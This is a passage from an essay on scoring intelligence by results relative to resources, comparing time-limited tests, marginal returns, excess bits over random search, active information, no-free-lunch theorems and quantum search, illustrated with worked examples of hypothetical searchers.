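Users of the formula could counteract this by giving trivial goals very little weight. For example, making a task's weight proportional to the resources a typical system spends on it would stop easy tasks from dominating just because they are easy. But Legg and Hutter's original weights would make things worse, since they favour simple environments, where success often takes few resources. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimated that under those weights the roughly 16 simplest environments would carry about 95% of the total weight.

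Goertzel has a separate measure, intellectual breadth, that identifies narrow specialists. It is the entropy of an agent's weighted reward per unit of resources on each task, after these values are scaled to add up to 1. The entropy is higher the more evenly the values are spread. Fixed Rule has a breadth of zero because it succeeds on only one task. But X also has a breadth of only about 0.01 bits, against 1 bit for Y, although X gets the same 10 bits on both tasks. X uses so few resources on Task 1 that this task accounts for 99.9% of its total. Breadth therefore measures how evenly an agent's efficiency is spread, and an agent that can do many things counts as narrow if one of them takes it far fewer resources than the others.

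In his 2021 review, Goertzel kept the formula but suggested, as an alternative, treating low use of time, memory and energy as goals in themselves and balancing them against the other goals, for instance by looking for a Pareto frontier. X and Y would then both be on the frontier, because X uses fewer resources on Task 1 and Y uses fewer on Task 2. He also wrote that neither a single number nor a list of numbers can measure intelligence in general, although particular aspects of it, such as skill at achieving goals, can be measured. The efficient score would then be one of several measurements of a system.

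### A time limit instead of a division

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test for people, apes and programs, however slow or fast. They also started from Legg and Hutter's definition, which leaves efficiency out. They objected that ignoring time makes building an intelligent system look easier than it is, because an exhaustive search might count as intelligent. Their test limits how long the agent has in each environment and bases the score on the rewards the agent gets before time runs out, rather than dividing by time.

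With a limit on the resources for each task, X and Y compare as follows.

| Limit per task | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 units | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 to 999 units | 10 bits | 20 bits |
| 1,000 units or more | 20 bits | 20 bits |

Once the limit reaches 10 units, X's success on Task 1 is worth no more than Y's, so a success that uses very few resources can't make up for failures on other tasks. With a limit of about a million steps, Searcher A likewise beats Fixed Rule, by 40 bits to 3. But the ranking depends on the limit, which someone has to choose, as Tyler pointed out.

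Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's solution is to use many limits, starting with a very short one. Their "anytime" test, which the examiner can stop at any moment, works like this:

1. The agent gets one microsecond in an environment of the lowest complexity. Complexity here is a variant of Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of running time to program length.
2. When time runs out, the test records the agent's average reward, which lies between −1 and 1.
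3. A positive reward raises the complexity of the next environment and a negative one lowers it, by up to half.
4. The next time limit is one and a half times as long, and the agent never sees the same environment twice.
5. The final score is the average over all the environments used.

One of their sample environments is a nine-by-nine grid in which two objects, called Good and Evil, move along repeating paths. The agent gets more reward the closer it is to Good and less the closer it is to Evil. Acting at random earns zero on average here, as in every environment the test allows, so an agent gains nothing by guessing quickly.

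Speed still affects the score, but far less than it would in a division. Suppose an agent needs one second per action. The first 35 environments have time limits shorter than a second, so it scores zero in them. A ten-minute test has time for 48 environments, so the agent can act in only 13. If it averages 0.5 in those, its score is about 0.14. A machine fast enough to act from the start that averages 0.5 throughout would score 0.5. Being a million times faster therefore raises the score less than fourfold, whereas dividing by time would raise it a millionfold.

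This is because the limits grow by a constant factor. An agent that is ten times slower misses about six more environments, whether it goes from a millisecond to ten milliseconds or from a second to ten seconds. In effect, the test penalizes an agent in proportion to the logarithm of its response time. If we average the bits of X and Y over limits spaced in the same way from 1 to 1,000 units, X gets 10 and Y gets 13.3, so Y scores higher, but by much less than on the ratio of totals.

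Speed matters less in a longer test, because the zeros from the shortest limits become a smaller share of the total. In a ten-hour test, the one-second agent could act in 23 of 58 environments, and with the same average reward it would score about 0.20.

Averaging the rewards also created a loophole. An agent could act quickly at random until its average was positive, then stop to preserve it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prevented this by counting fewer actions the longer an agent has been idle. If an agent takes 100 actions in the first 30 seconds of a minute and then stops, only the first 50 count. If it instead takes a single lucky action in the first second of the same minute and then stops, that action doesn't count.

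They acknowledge that a test of a given length scores slow agents less reliably than fast ones, and that they didn't know how long it would take to assess a human or an ape properly. The timed test also measures no resource except time, so a program that needs a data centre to answer in one second gets the same score as one that gives the same answers in one second on a laptop.

They also describe a version that counts interactions instead of seconds, so that two agents with identical behaviour get the same score even if one is much slower. Testing a slow agent this way can take a very long time. They recommend giving an unknown agent the timed test first and then the untimed one. An agent that does badly on the timed test and well on the untimed one is probably intelligent but slow. Alternatively, they suggest reporting two numbers, one for potential intelligence and one for speed.

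Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's later paper *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) gives a reason to keep the two apart. They point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lost the ability to speak and communicated through assistants and speech equipment. His slow, limited output would have severely hindered him on a conventional intelligence test, but they thought this alone was no reason to deny his intelligence.

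## Hanson's proposal to measure marginal returns

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tested agents under many time limits because any single limit favours some agents over others. Robin Hanson proposed a more general version of this idea when he objected to Yudkowsky's division in October 2008. He thought a measure should start from a production function, which gives a system's output on a task for any set of inputs and features. The function shows how fast output rises when one input or feature increases and the others stay the same. This rate is a partial derivative, which economists call a marginal return.

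Suppose a bakery's daily output follows this formula, where s stands for the bakers' skill:

loaves = s × √(bakers × ovens)

Bakers and ovens are inputs, and skill (s) is a feature. With s = 10, four bakers and nine ovens, the bakery makes 60 loaves a day, or 15 per baker. A fifth baker would raise output to about 67, so the marginal return on bakers is about 7 loaves. This is about half the average because the extra baker would share the same nine ovens. A tenth oven would add about 3 loaves, and raising s from 10 to 11 would add 6. An owner deciding whether to hire a fifth baker needs to know the marginal return, because the average overstates how much that baker would add.

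Intelligence would presumably be a feature like s, which raises output when inputs stay the same. Hanson thought the difficult part was deciding which inputs or features should count as a system's intelligence, and how to group many different tasks and inputs into a few categories. Researchers have studied how people's output varies with IQ on different tasks. Hanson considered even this research "pretty hard" and didn't see how to extend it to arbitrary systems.

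### Marginal returns for the four example systems

The four example systems have only one input, the number of steps R. Random Search gets log2 R bits, so its marginal return is the derivative, 1/(R ln 2), or about 1.44/R bits per step. The exact sum gives almost the same result, because the next step adds 1.44/(R + 1) bits on average. After a million steps, that is about 1.4 millionths of a bit.

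The return on one more step therefore shrinks as the search goes on, while the return per doubling stays at 1 bit.

| System | Bits from one more step, after R steps | At the end of its run | Bits per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher A | 2.89/R | 2.8 × 10^(−6) | 2 |
| Random Search | 1.44/R | 1.4 × 10^(−6) | 1 |
| Searcher B | 0.72/R | 6.6 × 10^(−13) | 0.5 |
| Fixed Rule | 0 from step 2 on | 0 | 0 |

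Yudkowsky first replied to Hanson that a partial derivative is also a ratio, of extra output to extra resource, and asked whether this was much less naive than dividing the totals. His objection is fair for the return per step. Searcher B's figure is tiny mainly because it ran a million times as long as Searcher A, and the ratio score had the same defect. The return per doubling avoids this because it compares proportional changes in R, so a system can't improve its score by stopping early. It also ranks Fixed Rule last, whereas the ratio score ranked it first.

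But ranking by return per doubling puts Searcher B below Random Search. With 2^40 steps, Searcher B gets 55 bits and Random Search gets 40, so Searcher B's result is about 33,000 times as rare. Random Search would need 2^55 steps to match it. Someone who chose by return per doubling would pick Random Search and get a worse result at every budget below 2^70 steps.

This happens because a derivative drops constants. If we gave Random Search a head start of 50 bits, its marginal returns would be the same as before at every budget, until it reached the 100-bit ceiling.

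Hanson's proposal can account for the head start, because he wanted the whole production function and its derivatives with respect to features. We can write Searcher B's curve as h + 0.5 log2 R, where h is the knowledge its designers built in. Each extra bit of h adds one bit to the result at any budget. Searcher B would need four times as many steps to gain that bit by searching, which is more than three trillion extra steps at the end of its run.

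### Output and prices

Yudkowsky's other replies concerned what goes into the function. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he argued that information can't be counted the way a bakery counts interchangeable loaves, because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. A laboratory that proves the same theorem twice hasn't doubled its output, and there is no obvious unit for adding different theorems together.

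Economists usually value resources at market prices. Yudkowsky thought this left the problem to hedge funds, since someone still has to decide what things are worth, and "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations". An AI's designers can't leave the valuing to others, because the AI has to do it itself. Prices also can't be used to measure how intelligent a whole economy is, because the economy sets them, and a more capable system might value the same resources differently. It might also do without money, or skip intermediate products that economists had been counting.

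He added that data on the market value of IQ cover only differences between humans, and asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run their hedge fund.

Hanson answered that a production function may leave out relevant details but is still far closer to reality than dividing by "resources". He also thought that inputs are harder to group and measure without a market, which is a difficulty for Yudkowsky's measure too. He said his objection to dividing by resources would hold even if output were measured as Yudkowsky wanted, by how far a system narrows the range of outcomes.

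This suggests a compromise in which bits are the output of the production function, as they are in the curves of the four example systems. Bits deal with the problem of adding up theorems, as long as every system faces the same task and baseline. But they don't provide a way to convert between inputs, such as memory and computing steps.

### Balancing resources inside a system

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Omohundro argued that systems that improve themselves come to allocate their resources by a universal principle, which he calls the resource balance principle. Each part of the system should get resources until one more unit would add the same expected utility in every part. If one part had a higher marginal return than the others, the system could do better by moving resources to it. This shared marginal return gives a single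 well-organized system a natural exchange rate between resources and expected utility. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) applies the same principle to dividing storage among memories and effort among mathematical theorems.

For example, suppose a system has three million steps to share between two separate searches, and a bit from either is worth the same. The first search has Searcher A's curve and the second has Random Search's. Their marginal returns are 2.89/R and 1.44/R, which are equal when the first search gets twice as many steps as the second. The best split therefore gives two million steps to the first search and one million to the second, which gains about a quarter of a bit over an even split.

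The principle also gives a way to account for resources. A step's opportunity cost is what it would have added in its best other use. Suppose this is a millionth of a bit. Each of the four example systems should then run until its next step would add less than that, which happens after 2.9 million steps for Searcher A, 1.4 million for Random Search and 0.7 million for Searcher B. If we subtract the opportunity cost of the steps, Searcher B gets 44 bits, Searcher A 40, Random Search 19 and Fixed Rule 3. If the opportunity cost per step is a thousand times lower, Searcher A gets 60 bits and Searcher B 49.

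These rankings are sensible, but they depend on the opportunity cost, which differs between users. Yudkowsky accepted that the balance principle makes it easy to compare algorithms for use inside an AI, but he thought it gave no good way to measure the power of the whole AI, because an outside observer can't assume that a mind is well balanced.

Five years later, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) applied the principle to how animals divide their energy between organs, which he thought an observer could presume to be roughly balanced. If a little more energy would help an animal's immune system much more than its brain, natural selection would favour animals that moved energy from the brain to the immune system. In a species near equilibrium, the marginal returns to energy in each organ, measured in reproductive success, should therefore be about equal.

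The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking had little value, selection would favor a smaller brain, and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Human brains instead evolved to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concluded that better wiring had raised the marginal return on brain tissue, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

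He acknowledged that this is very weak evidence of how intelligence scales with brain size when the wiring stays the same. The argument also requires distinguishing two returns: the extra thinking an animal gets from a bigger brain and the extra offspring it gets from more thinking. A richer diet might explain some of the brain growth by making a large brain easier to feed.

### Problems that limit the returns

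Searcher A's return per doubling drops from 2 to 0 when it reaches 100 bits because there is nothing better left to find, although its method is as good as before. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a mathematician who works on AI safety, proposed a way to quantify how much expertise helps with a prediction problem.

Let X be what a forecaster can observe and Y what they want to predict. The predictable information, E, is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. To measure the resources a forecast requires, we group all values of X that lead to the same forecast. The forecasting complexity, C, is the average number of bits needed to specify which group X is in. Predictive efficiency is E/C.

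In his example, X is a record of 100 fair coin flips, and Y is a flip of another coin whose chance of landing heads equals the share of heads in X. Only the number of heads in X affects this chance, so there are 101 groups (0 to 100 heads), and C is 4.37 bits.

Gietelink Oldenziel's estimate of about 0.02 bits for E, which gives an efficiency of 0.0046, is too high. The number of heads is usually within 5 of 50, and even a coin with a 55% chance of heads leaves 0.993 bits of uncertainty. Averaged over all possible records, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.99275, so E is about 0.007 bits and the efficiency about 0.0017.

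Predictive efficiency, like the ratio score, is an average return, but the marginal returns in this example fall sharply. A forecaster who notes only whether the record has at least 50 heads keeps about one bit and gets 0.0046 bits of predictable information, or 63% of the total. Keeping the exact count takes another 3.4 bits and adds only 0.0027 bits of predictable information.

One critic replied that an intelligent forecaster does extremely well on this task, because answering 50% is nearly optimal. The forecaster can use the rest of their intelligence on something else, so the example doesn't show that intelligence has low marginal returns. I think this is right about forecasters who can choose their problems, but someone whose job is to predict that particular coin will still gain very little from getting better at it.

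Another commenter cited the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, in which people in the top 0.01% of ability achieved disproportionately more than those in the top 1%. Gietelink Oldenziel didn't dispute this, and said that predictive efficiency is a description of a question or a field, not a judgment of its value. He had suggested that it is low in archaeology and long-term political forecasting, but didn't measure it in either.

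### Reinvesting the gains

The shape of the returns matters most if a system can use its intelligence to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky's 2013 report is mainly about this case. He illustrates it with the first artificial nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads to k new ones on average. Below k = 1, the reaction levels off. The Chicago reactor reached k = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. For an AI, k would be the improvement it gets from reinvesting one unit of improvement.

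The argument for k below 1 starts from search problems in which linear gains take exponentially more computing. An AI that spends w units of work on improving itself gets back log(w). This is the same curve as Random Search's, except that the AI uses its gains to take further steps. Reinvesting the gain raises its return only to log(w + log(w)). With logarithms to base 2 and about a million units of work, the AI gets 20 units back, and reinvesting those raises its return by only 0.00003.

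Yudkowsky thinks human evolution is evidence against such steep diminishing returns, because it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although he calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". He cites science as an example of diminishing returns, since the number of papers doubles about every 27 years, but he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. From these and other cases, he concludes that no single growth law covers all cognitive investments, and that economists should try to model the causes behind each curve.

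He set aside bits of optimization for this purpose because the narrowness of the target a process hits "does not correspond very directly to most historical observables". On this point he had moved closer to Hanson, who wanted to relate measurable outputs to measurable inputs.

They still disagreed about which inputs to include. Hanson had modelled a future economy of software copies of human brains, in which more computers mean more workers. Yudkowsky pointed out that computing power could also be used to make minds faster, larger or better designed, and expected higher marginal returns from each of these than from extra copies. He doubted, for example, that ten chimpanzees could replace one human thinker.

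Hanson wanted new abstractions to prove useful on familiar cases before anyone applied them to the distant future. When Yudkowsky took Hanson's model to imply that other investments had low returns, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model didn't mean he thought it was negligible. Taking a partial derivative with respect to the quality of a mind's design requires a number for that quality, and neither of them had one.

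### Small gains with large effects

Diminishing returns in bits don't have to mean diminishing effects on the world. The technologist Ramez Naam argued that diminishing returns would prevent runaway growth in machine intelligence. In his calculation, the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as its designers can do twice the work, so it can design a successor 1.41 times as intelligent as they are, or 70% as intelligent as itself. The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the machine could at least copy itself, and that Naam's calculation holds computing power fixed when the machine could acquire more.

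Branwen argues more generally that competition magnifies small advantages. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and advantages accumulate over repeated contests. For example, he estimates from chess ratings that a leading program of 2016 would win about 94% of its games against the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches.

He also compares animals by their number of neurons. A mouse has 71 million, 284 times as many as a fly, but hardly anyone would call it 284 times as intelligent. Humans have 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat, and have remade the planet. So a species can have enormous effects even if returns on neurons diminish. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra neurons, because brains also differ in organization, which Yudkowsky thinks explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

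Gietelink Oldenziel's coin shows how much a tiny amount of information can be worth. Suppose a bettor repeatedly bets at even odds on the next flip of a coin, each time after seeing a new record of 100 flips. They should stake 10% of their money on heads after a record with 55 heads, and 20% after one with 60. Their money then grows by an average of 0.00725 doublings per bet, which is exactly the predictable information in bits. It typically doubles every 138 bets and reaches about 150 times the starting amount after 1,000 bets.

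A commenter on a later repost of *Intelligence in Economics*, Yudkowsky's next post in the exchange with Hanson, made a similar estimate for real investors, writing that in 50 years Warren Buffett had used no more than a few bytes of information beyond what the average investor had. This is plausible, because an investor who beats the market by 10% every year for 50 years ends up with 117 times as much money as the market would have returned. That takes a minimum of 6.9 bits of extra information, which is slightly less than one byte.

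## Scores that set random search to zero

Return per doubling measures how fast a system improves but not where it started. Plain bits count everything the system achieves, including what random search would have found. A third approach measures from what random search would have achieved with the same resources, so a system scores above zero only if it does better than random search.

Yampolskiy (2011) bases a general theory on a comparison of this kind in *Efficiency Theory*. He starts from brute force, or exhaustive search, which he considers the easiest algorithm to design. He defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that are more efficient than brute force, and general intelligence as the same ability across a variety of problems.

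He also suggests a measure called "normalized efficiency", which is the number of computing steps an algorithm uses divided by the number brute force would need. The same ratio can be calculated for memory or for symbols sent over a channel. Because some brute-force algorithms are much slower than others, he compares against the most efficient one, which tries all the possible answers and none of the impossible ones. An algorithm that always opens a lock with 100,000 combinations within 1,000 tries would score 0.01.

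The definition concerns the person or machine that designs algorithms, but Yampolskiy gives no formula for getting from an algorithm's efficiency to its designer's intelligence. He thought that researchers could sort algorithms by the minimum intelligence needed to invent or understand them, but conceded that nobody can compute this yet and offered the number of scientific papers about a problem as a rough substitute. He also doesn't explain how to average over problems. He notes that an algorithm can often save time by accepting a worse solution, but doesn't say how much time saved makes up for a given loss of quality. His ratio therefore can't score Searcher A, which stops with a good candidate that is not the best one.

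### Dividing and subtracting

The behaviour of random search supplies an exchange rate. It gains one bit per doubling, so R steps are worth log2 R bits in the simplified form that the four example systems use. We can compare a system's B bits with this figure by division or by subtraction:

log-ratio score = B / log2 R

excess score = B − log2 R

| System | Bits in its run | log2 R | Log-ratio score | Excess score |
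|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Rule | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Random Search | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Searcher A | 40 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Searcher B | 55 | 40 | 1.375 | 15 |

Random search needs about 2^B steps to get B bits. The excess score is the base-2 logarithm of how many times more steps random search would need than the searcher used. Searcher A used 2^20 steps to get a result that would take random search 2^40, which is 2^20 times as many, so it scores 20. This score is the logarithm of the reciprocal of Yampolskiy's normalized efficiency. The log-ratio score instead compares the exponents, so a score of 2 means that random search would need the square of the number of steps the searcher used.

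Both scores fix the problem that exhaustive search caused for plain bits. On the example space, exhaustive search gets 100 bits in 2^100 steps, so its log-ratio is 1 and its excess is 0, which is no better than guessing.

The log-ratio score still puts Fixed Rule first, because the logarithm of its two steps is only 1. The logarithm of a single step is 0, so any program that guesses once and stops gets an infinite score. The excess score avoids this problem and gives the most sensible order so far: Searcher A, Searcher B, Fixed Rule, Random Search. Using the exact average for random search instead of the simplified one would lower Fixed Rule's excess score from 2 to 0.84.

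The two scores also change differently when the same method runs on a bigger machine. Until it reaches the 100-bit ceiling, Searcher A has a log-ratio of 2 at every budget, while its excess rises by one with each doubling of the budget and would be 40 after 2^40 steps. Random search with a 10-bit head start has an excess of 10 at every budget, but its log-ratio falls from 1.5 at 2^20 steps to 1.25 at 2^40. Each score is therefore independent of size for only one shape of performance curve.

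Searcher B does badly on both as it grows. Its excess is 35 after one step and 15 at the end of its run, and it would reach zero at 2^70 steps. Each doubling of its steps finds something better but lowers the score by half a bit, so someone who wanted Searcher B to look intelligent would stop it after one step. Subtracting the logarithm still leaves an incentive to stop early, though a far weaker one than dividing by R did.

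The log-ratio score seems to have no published advocate, and it is best treated as a construction for comparison. Its nearest established relative is the effective branching factor, which *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025) uses to compare search algorithms on a puzzle about packing pieces into a cube. Imagine a search as a tree in which each position leads to several others. The effective branching factor, b*, is the average number of positions that each one generates, and for a puzzle with seven levels it solves the equation

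1 + b* + (b*)^2 + … + (b*)^6 = N

where N is the total number of positions the search produced. If a blind search has b* = 10, it produces 1,111,111 positions. A rule of thumb that cuts b* to 3 brings this down to 1,093, which is close to the square root, so the log-ratio is almost exactly 2. The saving is a factor of about 1,000, or 10 bits of excess. In a puzzle with thirteen levels and the same branching factors, the log-ratio would still be about 2, but the excess would be 20.

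### An amoeba and a flatworm

The excess score does have advocates. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to single cells and tissues as well as to animals with brains. They define search efficiency as

K = log10(cost of a blind search / cost of the agent's search)

A K of zero means that the agent does no better than chance. Each extra point means that it is ten times as efficient, which equals 3.32 bits of excess.

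Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which follows a chemical trail towards food. They use measurements of how these cells wander without a trail to estimate that a cell moving at random would take about 17,500 seconds to cover a tenth of a millimetre. A cell that follows the trail takes about 100 seconds, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30, or a little over 7 bits. They point out that another standard formula for random movement would halve the 17,500 seconds, which lowers K by 0.3.

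Their second example is a flatworm whose head disintegrates in barium chloride solution. Within 37 days, the worm grows a new head that tolerates the chemical, and the activity of about 2,700 of its gene transcripts has changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of these. There are 5.6 × 10^27 ways to choose ten from 2,700. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, going through them all would take 1.9 × 10^20 years. That is about 10^21 times as long as the worm took, so K is about 21, or 70 bits.

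Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative, but nearly all of it comes from the number of genes, which they assumed to be ten. If five genes were enough, the same calculation would give a K of 8.6. The amoeba's score is much firmer, because biologists can watch a cell carry out the blind search. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is only as good as the blind search it assumes, and they consider it a strength that anyone using the measure has to state that assumption.

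### Active information

The idea of a logarithmic comparison with blind search is older, and it has an awkward history. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, used one to measure how much a search algorithm owes to knowledge of the problem. They define three quantities:

1. Endogenous information is log2(1/p), where p is the chance that a blind search succeeds.
2. Exogenous information is log2(1/q), where q is the chance that the search under study succeeds.
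3. Active information is the first minus the second, or log2(q/p).

They illustrate this with a combination lock that has five wheels of ten digits. Eight blind tries open it with probability 8/100,000, so the endogenous information is 13.6 bits. A searcher who is tipped off that every digit is even has only 3,125 combinations to try, and eight tries succeed with probability 8/3,125, or 8.6 bits. The tip therefore provides 5 bits of active information. If the tip is false, active information is negative, because the searcher avoids the right combination.

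When both searches get the same number of tries, active information closely resembles the excess score, but uses probabilities of success instead of achieved results. When the baseline is a single try, active information also includes the gain from repetition. Dembski and Marks calculate that Q random tries give about log2 Q bits, so 1,024 tries give only one bit more than 512. Subtracting the log2 Q bits leaves the excess score.

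They argued from this that a search that beats blind search must contain active information, and that in computer simulations of evolution the programmer puts it there, so it is wrong to credit the simulations with creating information. Dembski is a leading figure in the intelligent-design movement, which holds that living things show evidence of a designer. His blog post *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (Dembski, 2009) presented the work as support for the movement. A follow-up paper, *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010), extended the accounting to the difficulty of finding a good search method. *Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information* (2026), an episode of the intelligent-design podcast ID the Future, still describes the conservation of information as a pillar of the theory.

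Criticism began before publication. Erik (2007), in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, discussed a draft and grouped its new terms with Dembski's earlier ones, such as "specified complexity", which are also logarithms of probabilities. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) objected that the earlier measure assigns high information to highly ordered outcomes, which contain little in the standard theory because a short program can produce them. Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, continued the dispute over evolution after Dembski gave a seminar on the subject in Chicago.

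The arithmetic of active information doesn't depend on any of this. It measures how much better a search does than blind sampling, but not why the search suits the problem. If organisms with similar genes tend to survive about equally well, keeping the survivors and varying them slightly will beat sampling genes at random, even if nobody arranged the match. A high score is therefore not evidence of a designer or, more importantly for an intelligence measure, that the search itself is clever.

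### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems, published in 1997, show that all search methods perform equally well on average when every objective function is equally likely. This is because trying one option then reveals nothing about the others. Suppose three boxes each contain a prize or nothing, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. You learn nothing about the other two boxes by opening the first, so no rule for choosing the next box can help. A rule of trying next door after finding a prize beats a random choice if neighbouring boxes usually match, and does worse by the same margin if they usually differ.

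A method that beats random search on some functions must lose to it on others, and the gains and losses balance over all possible functions. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses performance as the inner product of two lists, each with one entry for every possible problem. One list describes how the method searches, and the other gives the probability that each problem comes up. A method performs better when the two lists line up more closely. Even a method that deliberately climbs when it should descend gains as much over the sensible method on some functions as it loses on others.

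Montañez (2016) calculated in *The Famine of Forte* that any fixed algorithm has b bits of active information per try on at most a 2^(−b) share of problems. Searcher A hits a 40-bit target once in 2^20 tries, while a blind try would hit it with probability 2^(−40), so A has 20 bits of active information per try. No algorithm could have that advantage on more than about one problem in a million.

This counts every conceivable problem equally, including those with misleading clues, but real problems are not spread evenly in this way. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that when the functions in a set are equally likely, all methods tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's values among the candidates always gives another function in the set. Shuffling the heights on a map of a hill gives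 noise, so a collection of real landscapes isn't closed under permutation, and they argue that problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to be. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that for functions of real numbers the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases.

Wolpert replies that the theorems don't imply that we should treat all problems as equally likely. Showing that some problems are more common in the world doesn't show which method to use, because a method could be suited to the wrong ones. I find this persuasive, and it means an excess score, such as Searcher A's 20 bits, describes a searcher and its problem together. Measuring general intelligence in Yampolskiy's sense, the ability to beat brute force on a variety of problems, requires choosing the problems and their weights, as Legg and Hutter did when they gave simpler environments more weight.

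The theorems also count only tries. A method that computes for a year between tries ranks equal to one that picks instantly, so the theorems don't show how an intelligence measure should count computation.

### Problems that come apart

A score of zero is supposed to mean no skill, but random search can score well above zero when it can check each part of a problem separately. Suppose a problem has ten parts, each worth 20 bits. Random search finds each part in about a million tries on average, so it finishes all ten in about 10.5 million, or 2^23.3. The complete solution is worth 200 bits because a blind guess would have to get every part right at once. Random search therefore gets an excess score of 200 − 23.3, or about 177 bits, and a log-ratio of 8.6, even though its excess score on each part alone is zero.

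Dembski and Marks analyse an even more extreme case, based on a phrase that the biologist Richard Dawkins used to illustrate cumulative selection: METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The phrase has 28 characters from an alphabet of 27, counting the space, so specifying it takes 133 bits. If the searcher learns after each try which characters are right and keeps them, it can try a row of As, then a row of Bs and so on, and needs at most 26 tries. The excess is 128 bits, although the method is very simple.

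Chis-Ciure and Levin list as an advantage of K that the scores of independent stages add up. This holds when the savings multiply, but not here, where each of the ten stages has a K of zero and the whole has a K of 53. A searcher who can check each part finds the parts one after another, so the effort for each part adds. The blind searcher in the baseline has to get all the parts right together, so the effort multiplies.

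The obvious fix is to give the baseline the same feedback as the searcher. Random search that can check each part then also needs 2^23.3 tries, so the excess falls to zero. But this also reduces the score of Searcher A, at the top of the table, to zero if it gets its bits by guessing at two independent halves. Whether Searcher A deserves its 20 bits depends on whether it worked out for itself that the problem splits, which neither B nor R records.

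The same doubt applies to the flatworm's score. The calculation does not rule out that cells could tell whether a change in one gene helped. If they could, 100,000 of them could test all 2,700 genes in a single 30-hour round, and 37 days would look slow.

Rarity can also mislead in one-part problems. A commenter under *How to measure optimisation power* noted that a random guess can be as likely to solve a subtraction problem as to satisfy a logical formula, even though any calculator can subtract and nobody knows a fast general method for satisfying logical formulas.

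### Quantum search

In 1996, Lov Grover published a quantum algorithm that beats random search without using any information about the problem's structure. A quantum computer can hold all the candidates at once, each with a number called an amplitude, and the chance of reading out a candidate is the square of its amplitude. With 2^40 candidates, every amplitude starts at about one in a million. Each query flips the sign of the target's amplitude, and the algorithm then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which at first adds about two millionths to the target's. After about 820,000 queries, the target's amplitude is close to 1, so reading out the result almost certainly gives the target. A classical random search would need hundreds of billions of tries.

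The number of queries Grover's algorithm needs grows with the square root of the number of candidates, so it gains two bits each time its queries double. On the 2^40 candidates it has a log-ratio of about 2 and an excess of about 20, the same as Searcher A, and it gets these scores on every problem, including the shuffled ones. A positive excess can therefore come from the hardware rather than from a match between method and problem. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because they assume that each try examines a single candidate.

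We could reset the zero for quantum machines by subtracting 2 log2 R. Searcher A would then score 0, Searcher B −25, Random Search −20 and Fixed Rule 1, the highest of the four. A zero point based on guessing therefore depends on the type of machine assumed.

### Lucky guesses

If a million people each make one guess at a problem, on average about one of them gets a result worth 20 bits or more. That person used one step, and log2 1 is zero, so their excess score is at least 20, which equals or exceeds Searcher A's.

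Averaging over repeated runs fixes this, since a single random guess averages 1.44 bits. A score from only one run can still be useful as evidence, because the chance that random search reaches an excess of e bits is about 2^(−e), whatever its budget, unless e is very small. An excess of 20 bits comes up by luck about once in a million runs. It is strong evidence of something better than guessing if we tested one system, but no evidence if we picked the best of a million. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022) develops a similar statistical test from active information, with estimates based on repeated, independent runs.

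Another repair is to adjust the running time for luck. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) describes a measure by Achille and Soatto for tasks whose answers a computer can check. The measure divides the running time by the probability of finding a verified answer within that time, and uses the running time that gives the smallest result. The lucky guesser takes one step with a one-in-a-million chance of success, which counts as a million steps, so its excess is zero.

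The lock example shows how this connects to active information. Suppose the person who knows that all the digits are even opens the lock on the eighth try. Finding the right combination counts as 16.6 bits and eight tries count as 3, so the excess is 13.6 bits. But the chance of succeeding within eight tries was 1 in 391, which is 8.6 bits of luck. Subtracting that leaves 5 bits, the active information from knowing that the digits are even.

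Physicists have used a similar correction on real programs. *Learning to Trace Seiberg Dualities* (2026) rates neural networks that guide a search for chains of steps between related physical theories. It compares their search effort with that of a blind search and of a search that uses some physics. It then multiplies the reduction in effort by the share of cases solved, so a network that is quick but solves few cases gets less credit.

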